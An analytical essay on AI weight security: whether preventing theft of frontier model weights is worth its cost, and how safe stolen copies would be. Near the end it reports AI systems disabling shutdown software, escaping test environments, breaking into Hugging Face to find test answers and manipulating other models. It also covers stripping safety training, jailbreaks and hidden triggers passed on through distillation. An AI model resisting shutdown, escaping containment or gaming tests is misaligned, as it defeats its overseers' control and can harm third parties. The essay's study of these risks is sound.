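The result about hostile laggards is less reassuring when applied to stolen weights. In the game that Stafford and colleagues analyse, a state catches up by learning more, and it can never use a version of the technology beyond its own level of knowledge. A thief who copies the weights can immediately use a capability beyond its own knowledge, but gets little of the understanding that made the leader's use of it safer, so the risk from the thief's use could stay high. The result fits the theft of research methods better than the theft of weights.

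### How large a gap extreme security needs

Extreme security breaks even when L equals C divided by q, which is 0.06 in the example. Rearranging the first two formulas gives the thief's risk at that point:

- With added risk, t = (C/q − (d′ − d)) / (1 − d′), which is about 0.045. The gap at that point is about −7.5 percentage points. The thief could be less than half as dangerous as the developer and preventing the theft would still be worth the cost.
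- With replaced risk, t = d′ + (C/q − (d′ − d)) / s, which is 0.22. The gap has to be at least ten points, which makes the thief nearly twice as dangerous as the developer.

These thresholds change a lot with q and C. If the security itself added a risk of only 0.01, a gap of zero would be enough to justify it with replaced risk, and even a perfectly safe thief would be worth stopping with added risk. If C stayed at 0.03 but extreme security cut the chance of theft by only 20 percentage points, the thief's risk would have to be about 0.15 with added risk and almost 0.45 with replaced risk. How much theft real security programmes prevent and how much risk they add are therefore as important as anything about the thief.

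The result also depends on how much pressure theft puts on the developer. With replaced risk and no safety gap, theft would have to raise the developer's own risk from 0.10 to 0.16 for extreme security to break even. The example assumed a rise to 0.12. Researchers disagree about whether theft would raise that risk at all. The forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* points out that winning a race is worth less if the loser can steal the result. In *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, Jordan also suspects that securing AI labs could make things worse.

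Someone unsure whether the added-risk or the replaced-risk version is right can average the two results, weighted by how likely each version is. If the thief is as careful as the developer, the net benefit of extreme security is 0.033 with added risk and −0.020 with replaced risk, so extreme security is worth having if the chance that the added-risk version is the better description is more than about 38%. If the thief's risk is 0.05, that chance would have to be over 94%. If the thief is reckless, extreme security is worth having under either version.

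### How catastrophe would have to happen

The choice between added and replaced risk depends on how one expects AI to cause a catastrophe. Some disasters could come from any organisation running a dangerous model, whether or not it was in the lead. An AI system might copy itself out of a poorly guarded data centre, or a careless operator might let outsiders use a model to design a pathogen. In such cases each extra organisation that holds a model adds to the danger, so added risk is the better description.

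In other accounts, whoever first builds an AI far beyond human ability determines the outcome for everyone, good or bad, regardless of what other developers were doing. Aschenbrenner's fear that a lead of a few months could give a decisive military advantage is close to this view. Someone who holds it can't also count the thief as a completely separate source of danger, because the thief's mistakes matter only if the thief is the first to build such an AI.

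Reality could lie between added risk, where the loser affects safety as much as the winner, and replaced risk, where the loser has no effect. The losing side might do some damage before the winner stops it, or after the winner fails to. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) allow for this with a measure of how much the eventual loser affects safety compared with the eventual winner. They find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's relative effect is larger.

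The type of thief also matters. A ransomware gang has almost no chance of ending up ahead of a frontier developer, so its s is close to zero. Under replaced risk, even extreme recklessness by the gang hardly matters. The gang is a serious danger only under added risk, and SL3 is already meant to stop thieves of this kind. A major state has a much higher s, so its safety practice matters under both descriptions. But such a state may also be able to build an equal model later, which weakens the case for keeping it out.

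### Published models of AI races

Game theorists and economists have modelled AI races for more than a decade, but none of the models below treats the copying of a weights file as a separate event. The closest, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, describes a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through "diffusion", the flow of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the capability gap each month and initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. Gan takes these numbers from a scenario or assumes them, and does not present them as estimates. The same is true of the model's safety gap, in which the follower builds up safety knowledge at half the leader's speed.

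Gan calculates the chance of catastrophe under two rules about when the danger ends. Under the first, it ends for both countries as soon as one of them has AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, perhaps because the winner intervenes against the loser. This is close to replaced risk, although both countries can still cause a catastrophe before then. Under the second, each country remains dangerous until it has such AI itself, which is added risk.

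| Policy | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Each country stays dangerous until it finishes | Second rule, with an equally careful follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries race at full speed | 80% | 99% | 94% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research | 29% | 94% | 62% |

The choice of rule changes the result by up to 65 percentage points, far more than in the invented example. The last column also shows that, under added risk, closing the safety gap helps a lot if the leader pauses, though a 62% chance of catastrophe remains. It hardly helps if both countries race. The added-risk formula also gives the 94% figure for two holders who each have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is the risk Gan assumes for a single country racing alone.

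Gan's closest calculation to theft halves the rate of diffusion, as a rough stand-in for better protection of algorithms. Under the first rule, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 29% to 18%. Only about four of those eleven points come directly from holding the follower back. The other seven come from the leader being able to pause for 15 months, rather than 12, without being overtaken. A leader that used its longer lead to build more powerful AI would lose most of the benefit. The calculation also omits the cost of protection, so it has no equivalent of C.

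Another of Gan's results is a reason to take C seriously. A monthly limit on the leader's risk lowers the danger from the leader alone from 75% to 65%, but raises the global danger in a race from 80% to 97% under the first rule. The limit slows the leader near the end, when AI is most capable, so the follower catches up. Security measures that slowed a developer at the same stage could have a similar effect.

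Gan's figures can also be used to estimate how much delay would make extreme security worthwhile against a thief who would catch up anyway. At the follower's assumed rate of learning, each year of safety research lowers the danger at a given level of capability by about 40%. In the invented example, extreme security would have to delay the reckless thief by about five months, the thief as careful as the developer by about a year, and the more careful thief by nearly five years. These numbers are guesses multiplied by guesses, but the pattern makes sense because a thief who is already careful has little left to learn.

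Diffusion is gradual and slows down as the follower gets closer, so a follower six months behind needs a full year to catch a leader that has stopped. Stealing the weights would let the thief catch up at once. A theft during a pause would therefore damage the leader's position more than faster diffusion would, at least if the thief had enough computing power to use the weights.

An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), assumes replaced risk. Several teams compete, each with a fixed level of ability and a level of safety that it chooses, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety, so the losers' safety makes no difference.

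When the teams know one another's abilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead in ability divided by "enmity", which measures how much each team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team with a lead of 0.5 would choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. If spies halved its lead, the chance would rise to 75%. No team in this model is more careless by nature than another, so all of the increase comes from pressure on the leader. In the symbols used above, d′ − d would be 0.25, which is more than enough to justify extreme security with replaced risk and no safety gap. The invented example led to the opposite conclusion mainly because it assumed that pressure adds only two percentage points.

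*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* applies this reasoning to spying. Spying shrinks the leader's lead, gives each side more information about the other and increases hostility, and all three tend to raise the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The paper also considers an early account of the work by Stafford and colleagues, in which a closer race can be safer, but judges that the added hostility would outweigh this benefit. It concludes that people worried about AI safety may have reason to oppose espionage even if they do not care which project wins. This is a case for security that does not depend on a safety gap, although the paper also warns that secrecy could make AI systems harder to understand.

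*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) leaves even less room for a gap. In its model, two firms develop AI while the world's ability to handle it safely improves at a steady rate, and the risk depends only on how far the more capable firm has moved beyond that common safety level. A thief who only drew level with that firm would add no danger directly, so L would consist entirely of the change in how fast the two firms advanced afterwards. The model suits people who think the danger lies in creating more powerful AI rather than in the number of organisations running it. It would be the wrong choice for anyone worried about careless operators, because neither firm has safety practices of its own.

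The other extreme is a world with no secrets. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing companies whose risks add up. In the model, three racing companies have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If each published every finding immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace that a common rule would set, reducing the chance to 6%. Theft, unlike instant publication, usually benefits one rival and stays hidden. The model also leaves out leaks to foreign competitors, which SL5 is mainly meant to prevent.

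### Limits of the calculation

The added-risk formula assumes that the developer's and the thief's chances of catastrophe are independent, which is doubtful because both run the same model. If training has given the model a dangerous hidden aim, both are in danger, and if it has not, both may be fairly safe. In the extreme case where the two risks overlap completely, the chance of catastrophe after a theft is the larger of d′ and t. With a thief as careful as the developer, the net benefit then drops from 0.033 to −0.020, the same as with replaced risk. With the reckless thief it is still 0.07. The more the danger comes from the weights rather than the people running them, the more the added-risk case depends on a safety gap after all.

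Assuming only one thief has the opposite effect. Several states might steal the same model, or one might sell it on. If three separate thieves each had a risk of 0.05, and extreme security would stop either all of them or none, the net benefit with added risk would rise from 0.002 to about 0.043. Several careful thieves can therefore be as worrying as one careless thief. With replaced risk, the number of thieves matters less because they would be competing for the same lead.

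The calculation also assumes that everyone's responses stay fixed. A commenter on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* objects to narrow game-theoretic models for this reason. A government that believed a rival was far ahead might attack it, cut off its supplies or start a war, but a model about precautions leaves these moves out. Better security could provoke them by leaving that government no other way to catch up, or it could equally discourage them by hiding the size of the developer's lead.

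Finally, the formulas leave out the other harms of theft, such as hostile use and a lost lead. If M is the size of these harms, measured on the same scale as catastrophe risk, the net benefit becomes q(L + M) − C. With replaced risk and no safety gap, extreme security then breaks even when M is 0.04, so the other harms would have to be as bad as an extra four percentage points of catastrophe risk.

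## Which safety measures a thief gets with the weights

The simple model represented a thief's safety practice with one number, t. That number depends partly on what sort of organisation the thief is and partly on which of the developer's precautions are copied along with the weights, since only some are.

| Safety measure | Where it is | After a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful requests and behave well | In the weights | The thief gets it and can remove it |
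| Dangerous knowledge left out of the training data | Missing from the weights | The thief's copy lacks it too, unless the thief adds it |
| Classifiers that block misuse | In separate models | Stay with the developer |
| Usage monitoring and account bans | On the developer's servers | Stay with the developer |
| Staged release, repairs and withdrawal | In the developer's hands | The developer has no such power over the stolen copy |
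| Knowledge of the model's flaws | In documents and people's heads | Stays behind unless the thief also takes documents |
| The flaws themselves | In the weights | The thief gets them |

### Safeguards outside the weights

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the protections the company put around Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025. Classifiers, which are separate language models, read the requests and answers and block help with biological weapons. Slower systems check conversations afterwards for anything the classifiers missed. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, and aims to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of learning about a new one.

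The weights file does not include the developer's ability to control who uses the model, improve its safeguards or withdraw it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says that a developer who publishes a model's weights loses this ability permanently. Theft has the same effect on the stolen copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of withdrawal. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old version. OpenAI could not have withdrawn a copy on someone else's computers.

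How much a thief loses by not having these safeguards depends on how it uses the model. Most of them guard against misuse by the developer's customers. An intelligence service that runs the model on an isolated network for a few hundred analysts has no anonymous customers to ban, so it loses little. It would still have to build, from scratch, a way to detect misuse by its staff or misbehavior by the model. A criminal group selling access to strangers would need nearly all the safeguards Anthropic describes and would be unlikely to build any of them.

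The safety measures a thief gets also depend on when the model is stolen. In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and fixes the problems they find. Someone who steals an unreleased model gets it before those fixes, and perhaps before the developer has finished its safety training. The target Banerjee considers most valuable, an unreleased model that speeds up the developer's own research, may therefore have the least safety training.

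### Flaws and the knowledge of them

After months of testing, a developer knows a good deal about how its model fails, such as which jailbreaks work and which tasks it cheats on. A thief who steals the weights gets all of these flaws but may not get the developer's record of them.

The thief could steal the list as well. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, recalls in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. Toner estimates that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes, whereas a research secret may be a single sentence in an internal message. A thief that can steal terabytes of weights can also steal a test report, if it thinks to look for one. Developers also publish some of their test results.

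Employees' unwritten knowledge is harder to steal, and a thief cannot steal what the developer learns after the theft. If the developer discovers a dangerous flaw six months later, it can repair its own copy of the model but not the thief's, which it may not even know exists.

The thief can also use its copy against the developer. Bengio and colleagues note that studying a model whose weights are available can reveal weaknesses in similar closed models. A thief could look for jailbreaks without being monitored or risking a ban, then try them on the developer's public service. In the simple model, this raises the developer's risk after a theft (d′) as well as the thief's.

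### How easily safety training comes off

Evidence on removing safety training comes from open-weight models, whose users are in much the same position as a thief. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) reports a trial in which researchers sent 27 models requests for help with terrorism. Two models that had been deliberately stripped of their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals.

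The refusals that remain after a theft offer modest protection even when nobody tampers with them. The researchers tried each request once, without jailbreaks. Changing the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

The usual figure for the cost of removing a model's safety training is under $200, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces to work on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Llama 2 is now old and fairly small, but safety training has not been much harder to remove from larger models. The Combating Terrorism Center says that people have removed it from large open-weight models within days of release, and that someone has removed it from Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters. Models can lose some of their abilities in the process. As of July 2026, nobody had shown publicly whether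 safety training is any harder to remove from the newest and largest models.

Defences against the removal of safeguards have mostly failed. *TamperBench* (2026), which covers 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering, finds that current defences added during safety training are largely unsuccessful. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) treats resistance as the number of training steps that harmful retraining takes. Extra steps can prevent accidental misuse, but no known method definitively stops motivated attackers, who vary in skill and budget. Casper and colleagues likewise think that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so a defence can at most make the work burdensome. A retraining cost that deters a hobbyist would not deter a state that can spend $1 billion on one operation.

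Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better than adding defences later. In 2025 researchers from UK AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI found that it could be over ten times more effective against harmful retraining. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, told the University of Oxford (2025) that a model trained this way "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training.

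Later results are more mixed. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can keep a whole field of science out of a model but does little for habits such as refusing harmful requests, and that one attempt to use it on OpenAI's gpt-oss model was ineffective. In October 2026 UK AISI tested filtering in open-weight protein models and found it effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" (further training).

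Filtering would be most useful against a gang that wanted help with a pathogen and had no experts of its own. A major state has weapons scientists and could train the model on the missing material. A developer also can't filter out the skills it built the model to have. A model meant to automate AI research must be able to do that research, so a thief who steals it for that purpose can use it that way.

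### What depends on the thief

A thief can choose how much of the safety training to keep. Even an agency that removes the model's refusals has good reason to make sure the model stays honest and does not resist being shut down.

A thief may find it difficult to preserve a stolen model's safety training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken this training when they retrain a model for other purposes, and that standard tests often miss the damage. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes the same problem among organisations that reuse retrained models without repeating the original safety training. It offers a patch to apply after retraining, but does not claim that the patch restores everything. A developer who adapts its own model can run the safety training again. A thief has the result of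 that training but not the data and methods behind it, so adapting the model with the same care could still leave the thief's copy less safe than the developer's.

The thief can add its own safeguards. Anthropic made its classifiers by listing allowed and prohibited uses, generating artificial examples of each, and training language models on them. A competent state laboratory could do the same, using the stolen model to generate the examples.

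The thief also has to guard its copy. Even if its security is as good as the developer's, there are now two places to steal the weights from. If, for illustration, each copy independently had a 10% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks would be 19%. It would be higher if the thief's security were worse than the developer's.

If the thief trains new models on the stolen model's answers, it can pass on problems in ways that are hard to see. *Imprinting* (2026) built models that were willing to accept harm and trained other models on their answers. The other models also became willing to accept harm, even though the answers contained no harmful requests or refusals.

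Having the weights could make this worse. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes models with a hidden trigger that made them refuse. Models trained only on their written answers inherited little of this behaviour, but models trained on the probabilities behind each word could inherit substantially more. An ordinary customer usually sees only the text, while anyone with the weights can also read the probabilities. A thief who trains its own models on those probabilities may pass hidden flaws on to them. A developer runs the same risk when it trains successor models, but it knows more about what to look for.

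### Are distilled copies less safe?

In 2026 US companies made a related claim about distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and said that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards". By October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) had narrowed the claim to say that such models had "in practice, been released without proportionally robust safeguards". The February wording suggests that the safeguards are lost in distillation itself, while the October wording is about what the companies released.

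Some laboratory results support the February version. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), researchers trained a small model on a medical model's answers and then sent it 50 harmful requests. It gave unsafe answers to 43, compared with 33 for the medical model and 23 for the small model before this training. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that distillation on harmless tasks can weaken the student model's existing refusals. In *DART* (2026), a student learned its teacher's reasoning but not the constraints that kept the teacher's answers safe.

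Other results are less one-sided. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models distilled from a reasoning model with ordinary ones. On one privacy test, the distilled models leaked information in 50% of cases and the ordinary ones in 97%, but the distilled models produced about twice as many stereotypes when given harmless prompts. *SafeSteer* (2026) shows that a developer can distil safety on purpose. Its teacher refused almost everything, including harmless requests, and the student learned the safety behaviour without the excessive refusals. Toner points out that major AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, and nobody argues that those versions must lack safeguards.

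Evidence from the accused companies' models is also inconclusive. MiniMax ran the largest of the three campaigns, with over 13 million exchanges, yet its model ranked close behind Claude and Falcon3, an Emirati model, which were the safest in the terrorism trial. The evidence on hacking fits Anthropic's claim better. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that British and American government testers found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. CAISI (2026), the American testing body, called the safeguards and security of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 "mixed" and found that the model would help to develop software exploits. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of distillation, including Z.ai and Moonshot.

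Even these cases do not show that distillation caused the weakness, since each company also decides how much of its own safety training to do. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) wants the US government to study whether distillation transfers safeguards or strips them away. The evidence so far fits the cautious claim in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that the original developer's guardrails "do not necessarily transfer".

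We can learn little about stolen copies from evidence about distilled ones, because theft copies everything in the weights, while distillation copies only part of the model's behaviour. A careful organisation would get more of Claude's safety training by stealing Claude than by distilling it, but it would also get any hidden flaws, which distillation might leave behind. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) developed methods that keep the gains in ability from distillation while greatly reducing the transfer of an arbitrary preference for a certain animal. They used this preference as a stand-in for dangerous aims.

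### The part of the gap that theft creates

Stealing the weights leaves any thief at a disadvantage in safety, even one that is as careful as the developer, keeps all the safety training and wants no catastrophe. The thief starts without the developer's classifiers, monitoring and safety training methods, and without most of the developer's experience with the model. If it wants to keep the theft secret, it cannot pay the public to look for jailbreaks or invite outside testers. It will also miss the developer's later fixes.

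A competent thief could make up for most of the missing safeguards within months. But SL5 is mainly meant to prevent the theft of a model that can automate AI research, and the thief would want to use that model immediately. To be as careful as the developer, the thief would have to wait until it had rebuilt the safeguards, losing some of the time it stole the model to gain. Caution therefore delays the thief more than it delays the developer, even if both value it equally.

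Everything else depends on the thief: whether it strips out the safety training, replaces the missing safeguards, protects its copy and takes care with the next model. These choices probably matter more than what every thief loses. If the theft alone raised an equally careful thief's risk of catastrophe from 12% to 15%, the net benefit of extreme security in the invented example would rise from 0.033 to 0.046 with added risk, but only from −0.020 to −0.014 with replaced risk. With replaced risk, extreme security breaks even at a gap of ten percentage points, so the thief's own carelessness would have to add at least seven points to the three from the theft.

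## How large the safety gap is for each kind of thief

Nobody has measured how likely any organisation's use of AI is to end in catastrophe, so estimates of the safety gap have to rely on indirect evidence. Researchers have graded companies' published policies, tested how models respond to dangerous requests and described how companies release their models. Several developers have also reported their own serious failures. Nearly all of this evidence concerns companies that sell or publish AI, so it is most useful for judging thieves that are companies and least useful for judging the secret services that SL5 is supposed to keep out.

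Because the gap is a difference between two risks, the developer's record matters as much as the thief's.

### Criminals and terrorists

No index grades criminal gangs on safety, so the argument for a large gap relies on what gangs lack. A gang has no team to test a model for hidden dangers, no regulator overseeing it, and little reason to rebuild the safeguards that remain with the developer when the weights are stolen.

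*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how such groups could help one another. The framework, written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, sorts the people who might misuse a published model into four tiers. Ordinary users rely on jailbreaks that others have posted. Skilled developers can retrain a model on a single machine with public tools. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it. The best-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to an AI company's. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone with fewer skills. A gang that stole a closed model could do the same, and thousands of careless people would then hold the model instead of one.

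Running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues think the risk of frontier misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. A small group with a stolen frontier model might be able to run only a handful of copies. Even with no precautions, it could hardly automate AI research or cause accidents that require a great many copies working together. So even if its precautions were far worse than the developer's, its chance of causing an accidental catastrophe might be only somewhat higher, or even lower. This reasoning does not apply to accidents that need only one copy, such as a model spreading to other machines by itself.

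Terrorists are dangerous mainly because of what they intend, not because of their safety practices. Even the evidence for that danger is thin. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay about published models, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that the median death toll of the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more effective, and expects governments to crack down after the first few deaths. He concedes that attacks may be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no small attack comes first as a warning.

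### How an index grades rival companies

The broadest comparison of companies is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains. Seven researchers and governance experts graded each company from A to F in each domain, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table gives the overall scores and the scores for three of the domains.

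| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | F |
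| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F |

The three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the six Western ones 1.54, so the index supports some gap between the two groups. But the scores of individual Western companies differ by much more than those averages do. xAI scores 2.01 points below Anthropic, almost as far as DeepSeek, which scores 2.19 points below. If Z.ai stole a model from Anthropic, the model would go to a company with a much lower score, but Z.ai scores slightly higher than xAI, so the gap for a model stolen from xAI would be negative by this measure.

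The index grades the safety work that outsiders can see, not the risk of an accident. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, including whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. A company that tested its models thoroughly but kept the results secret would score badly. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. No one knows how many percentage points of catastrophe risk a difference of one grade point represents.

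How the companies compare also depends on the domain. Z.ai and Alibaba failed on risk assessment, which covers practices such as testing for dangerous abilities and letting outsiders examine a model before release. But they did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, where the evidence includes benchmark tests of the models. The best grade in existential safety, the domain closest to the catastrophes in the simple model, was D+. The reviewers called even the leading companies' efforts there "entirely inadequate". Anthropic and OpenAI may be well ahead of DeepSeek in this domain and still carry a large risk.

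None of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework when the institute stopped collecting evidence. Twelve developers worldwide had done so by December 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. But a framework only states what a company intends to do, and the institute's reviewers complained that the Western ones often lack measurable thresholds and independent audits.

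### Tests of Chinese and Western models

Testing the models directly avoids judging companies by their paperwork. The largest differences come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

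Those results are now more than a year old, and a newer Chinese model did much better. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, the American testers ran several kinds of test:

- They sent the model 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. It refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
- They tried 31 public methods of hijacking an agent, and none succeeded. Against attacks that an automated system had tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but less well than the American closed ones.
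- They asked sensitive questions about biology. GLM-5.2 answered more of these than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.
- They gave it ten tasks that involved building a working software exploit, without an openly malicious purpose. It never refused.

CAISI compared a bare model with complete products. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but tested the safeguards of the American models in their public versions, with any extra classifiers switched on. CAISI warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results.

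*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint British and American test of Moonshot's model, has the opposite limitation. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the results cannot show whether Moonshot's safeguards, which did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting attacks, were worse than the American ones.

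Both tests mainly concern protecting a model against its own customers, so they are much more relevant to corporate thieves than to intelligence services.

Other tests measure whether a model stays under its operator's control, which is relevant to any thief. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 such evaluations on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in several of them, including tests involving blackmail. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of trials. Explicitly instructing it to allow the shutdown cut this to 2%.

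Fangcun cautions that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so its normal behaviour may differ. The trials did not include a Western model, so they are evidence of a problem at DeepSeek but not of a safety gap. The drop from 39% to 2% also suggests that a careful thief who gave the right instruction would have had far less trouble than a careless one with the same weights.

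The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, tested eight Chinese and ten Western models for its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The tests covered seven kinds of danger, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. The researchers placed each result in a green, yellow or red zone, where yellow is an early warning and red means that development or deployment should stop. No model reached the red zone, and none reached even the yellow zone for hacking, but the study dates from July 2025 and newer models are far better at hacking.

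In a February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested newer models, again from both countries. In one experiment, ten models tried to manipulate how other AI models voted. ByteDance's Doubao succeeded most often (94%), closely followed by Google's Gemini 3 Pro (93%). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded least often (65%), followed by the Chinese MiniMax-M2.1 (68%). The four American models averaged 79% and the six Chinese ones 83%. In a second experiment, models tried to reverse another model's opinion, and the American ones were slightly more persuasive on average.

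The two Shanghai studies largely measure what models can do or tend to do under pressure. A model that is good at manipulation is more dangerous when the company running it is careless, so similar scores do not mean that the companies are equally careful. The studies are still evidence against the idea that Chinese models are inherently more dangerous than Western models of similar ability.

### How companies release their models

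Z.ai is the best recent example of how a Chinese developer acts when it thinks a model is dangerous. In August 2026 it warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Tse and colleagues write that vetted security partners examined the model first, a wider group then got access through Z.ai's own service, and the company published the weights last. OpenAI and Anthropic also release some models to selected partners first, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

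The difference is the last step, which Z.ai cannot undo. Two weeks is also a short time to find the problems in a frontier model. A company with this business model that stole weights might well use them to build and publish a new model. Misuse by outsiders would then be more likely than if the original developer had kept the model on its own servers.

Tse and colleagues' framework recommends stricter practices than the Future of Life Institute's reviewers could find evidence of at Z.ai in June. Under the framework, developers should assume that someone will retrain a published model for harm, and should measure what the model can do after such retraining. If the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, the developer may publish. If it is tolerable only with precautions, the developer should stage or restrict the release, and if the model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend the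 release. The framework leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, though a companion framework covers it. The framework is guidance from November 2026, so it is better evidence of what one Chinese developer accepts in principle than of what Chinese developers generally do.

Outside checks on Chinese companies also exist. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, has invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments.

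Western practice on open-weight releases has been no more consistent. Özcan and colleagues reported in July 2025 that developers had no common standard for deciding when to publish a model, so one company could freely publish what another considered too dangerous. Meta had just published its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own framework. Mistral had published a framework for moderating users' inputs but nothing on testing for dangerous abilities. On this evidence, companies differ more clearly by whether they publish their weights than by nationality.

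### The developers' own record in 2026

The AI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 turned out to come from OpenAI. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) explains that two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, escaped from their test environment and broke into the platform to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped them.

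In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI, one of the three companies with the highest safety scores, failed to contain a frontier model, and other incidents have been reported. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the day before OpenAI admitted responsibility, it had described a separate case in which a pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* links to reports that Anthropic said Claude had hacked three companies, and that UK AISI had found 19 instances in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models attempted attacks.

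The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports a similar incident involving a Chinese model. An American security firm claims that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a British government test environment. The article also mentions comparable breaches at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Because the environment belonged to the testers, the incident is evidence about the model and the testers' precautions more than about Moonshot's precautions.

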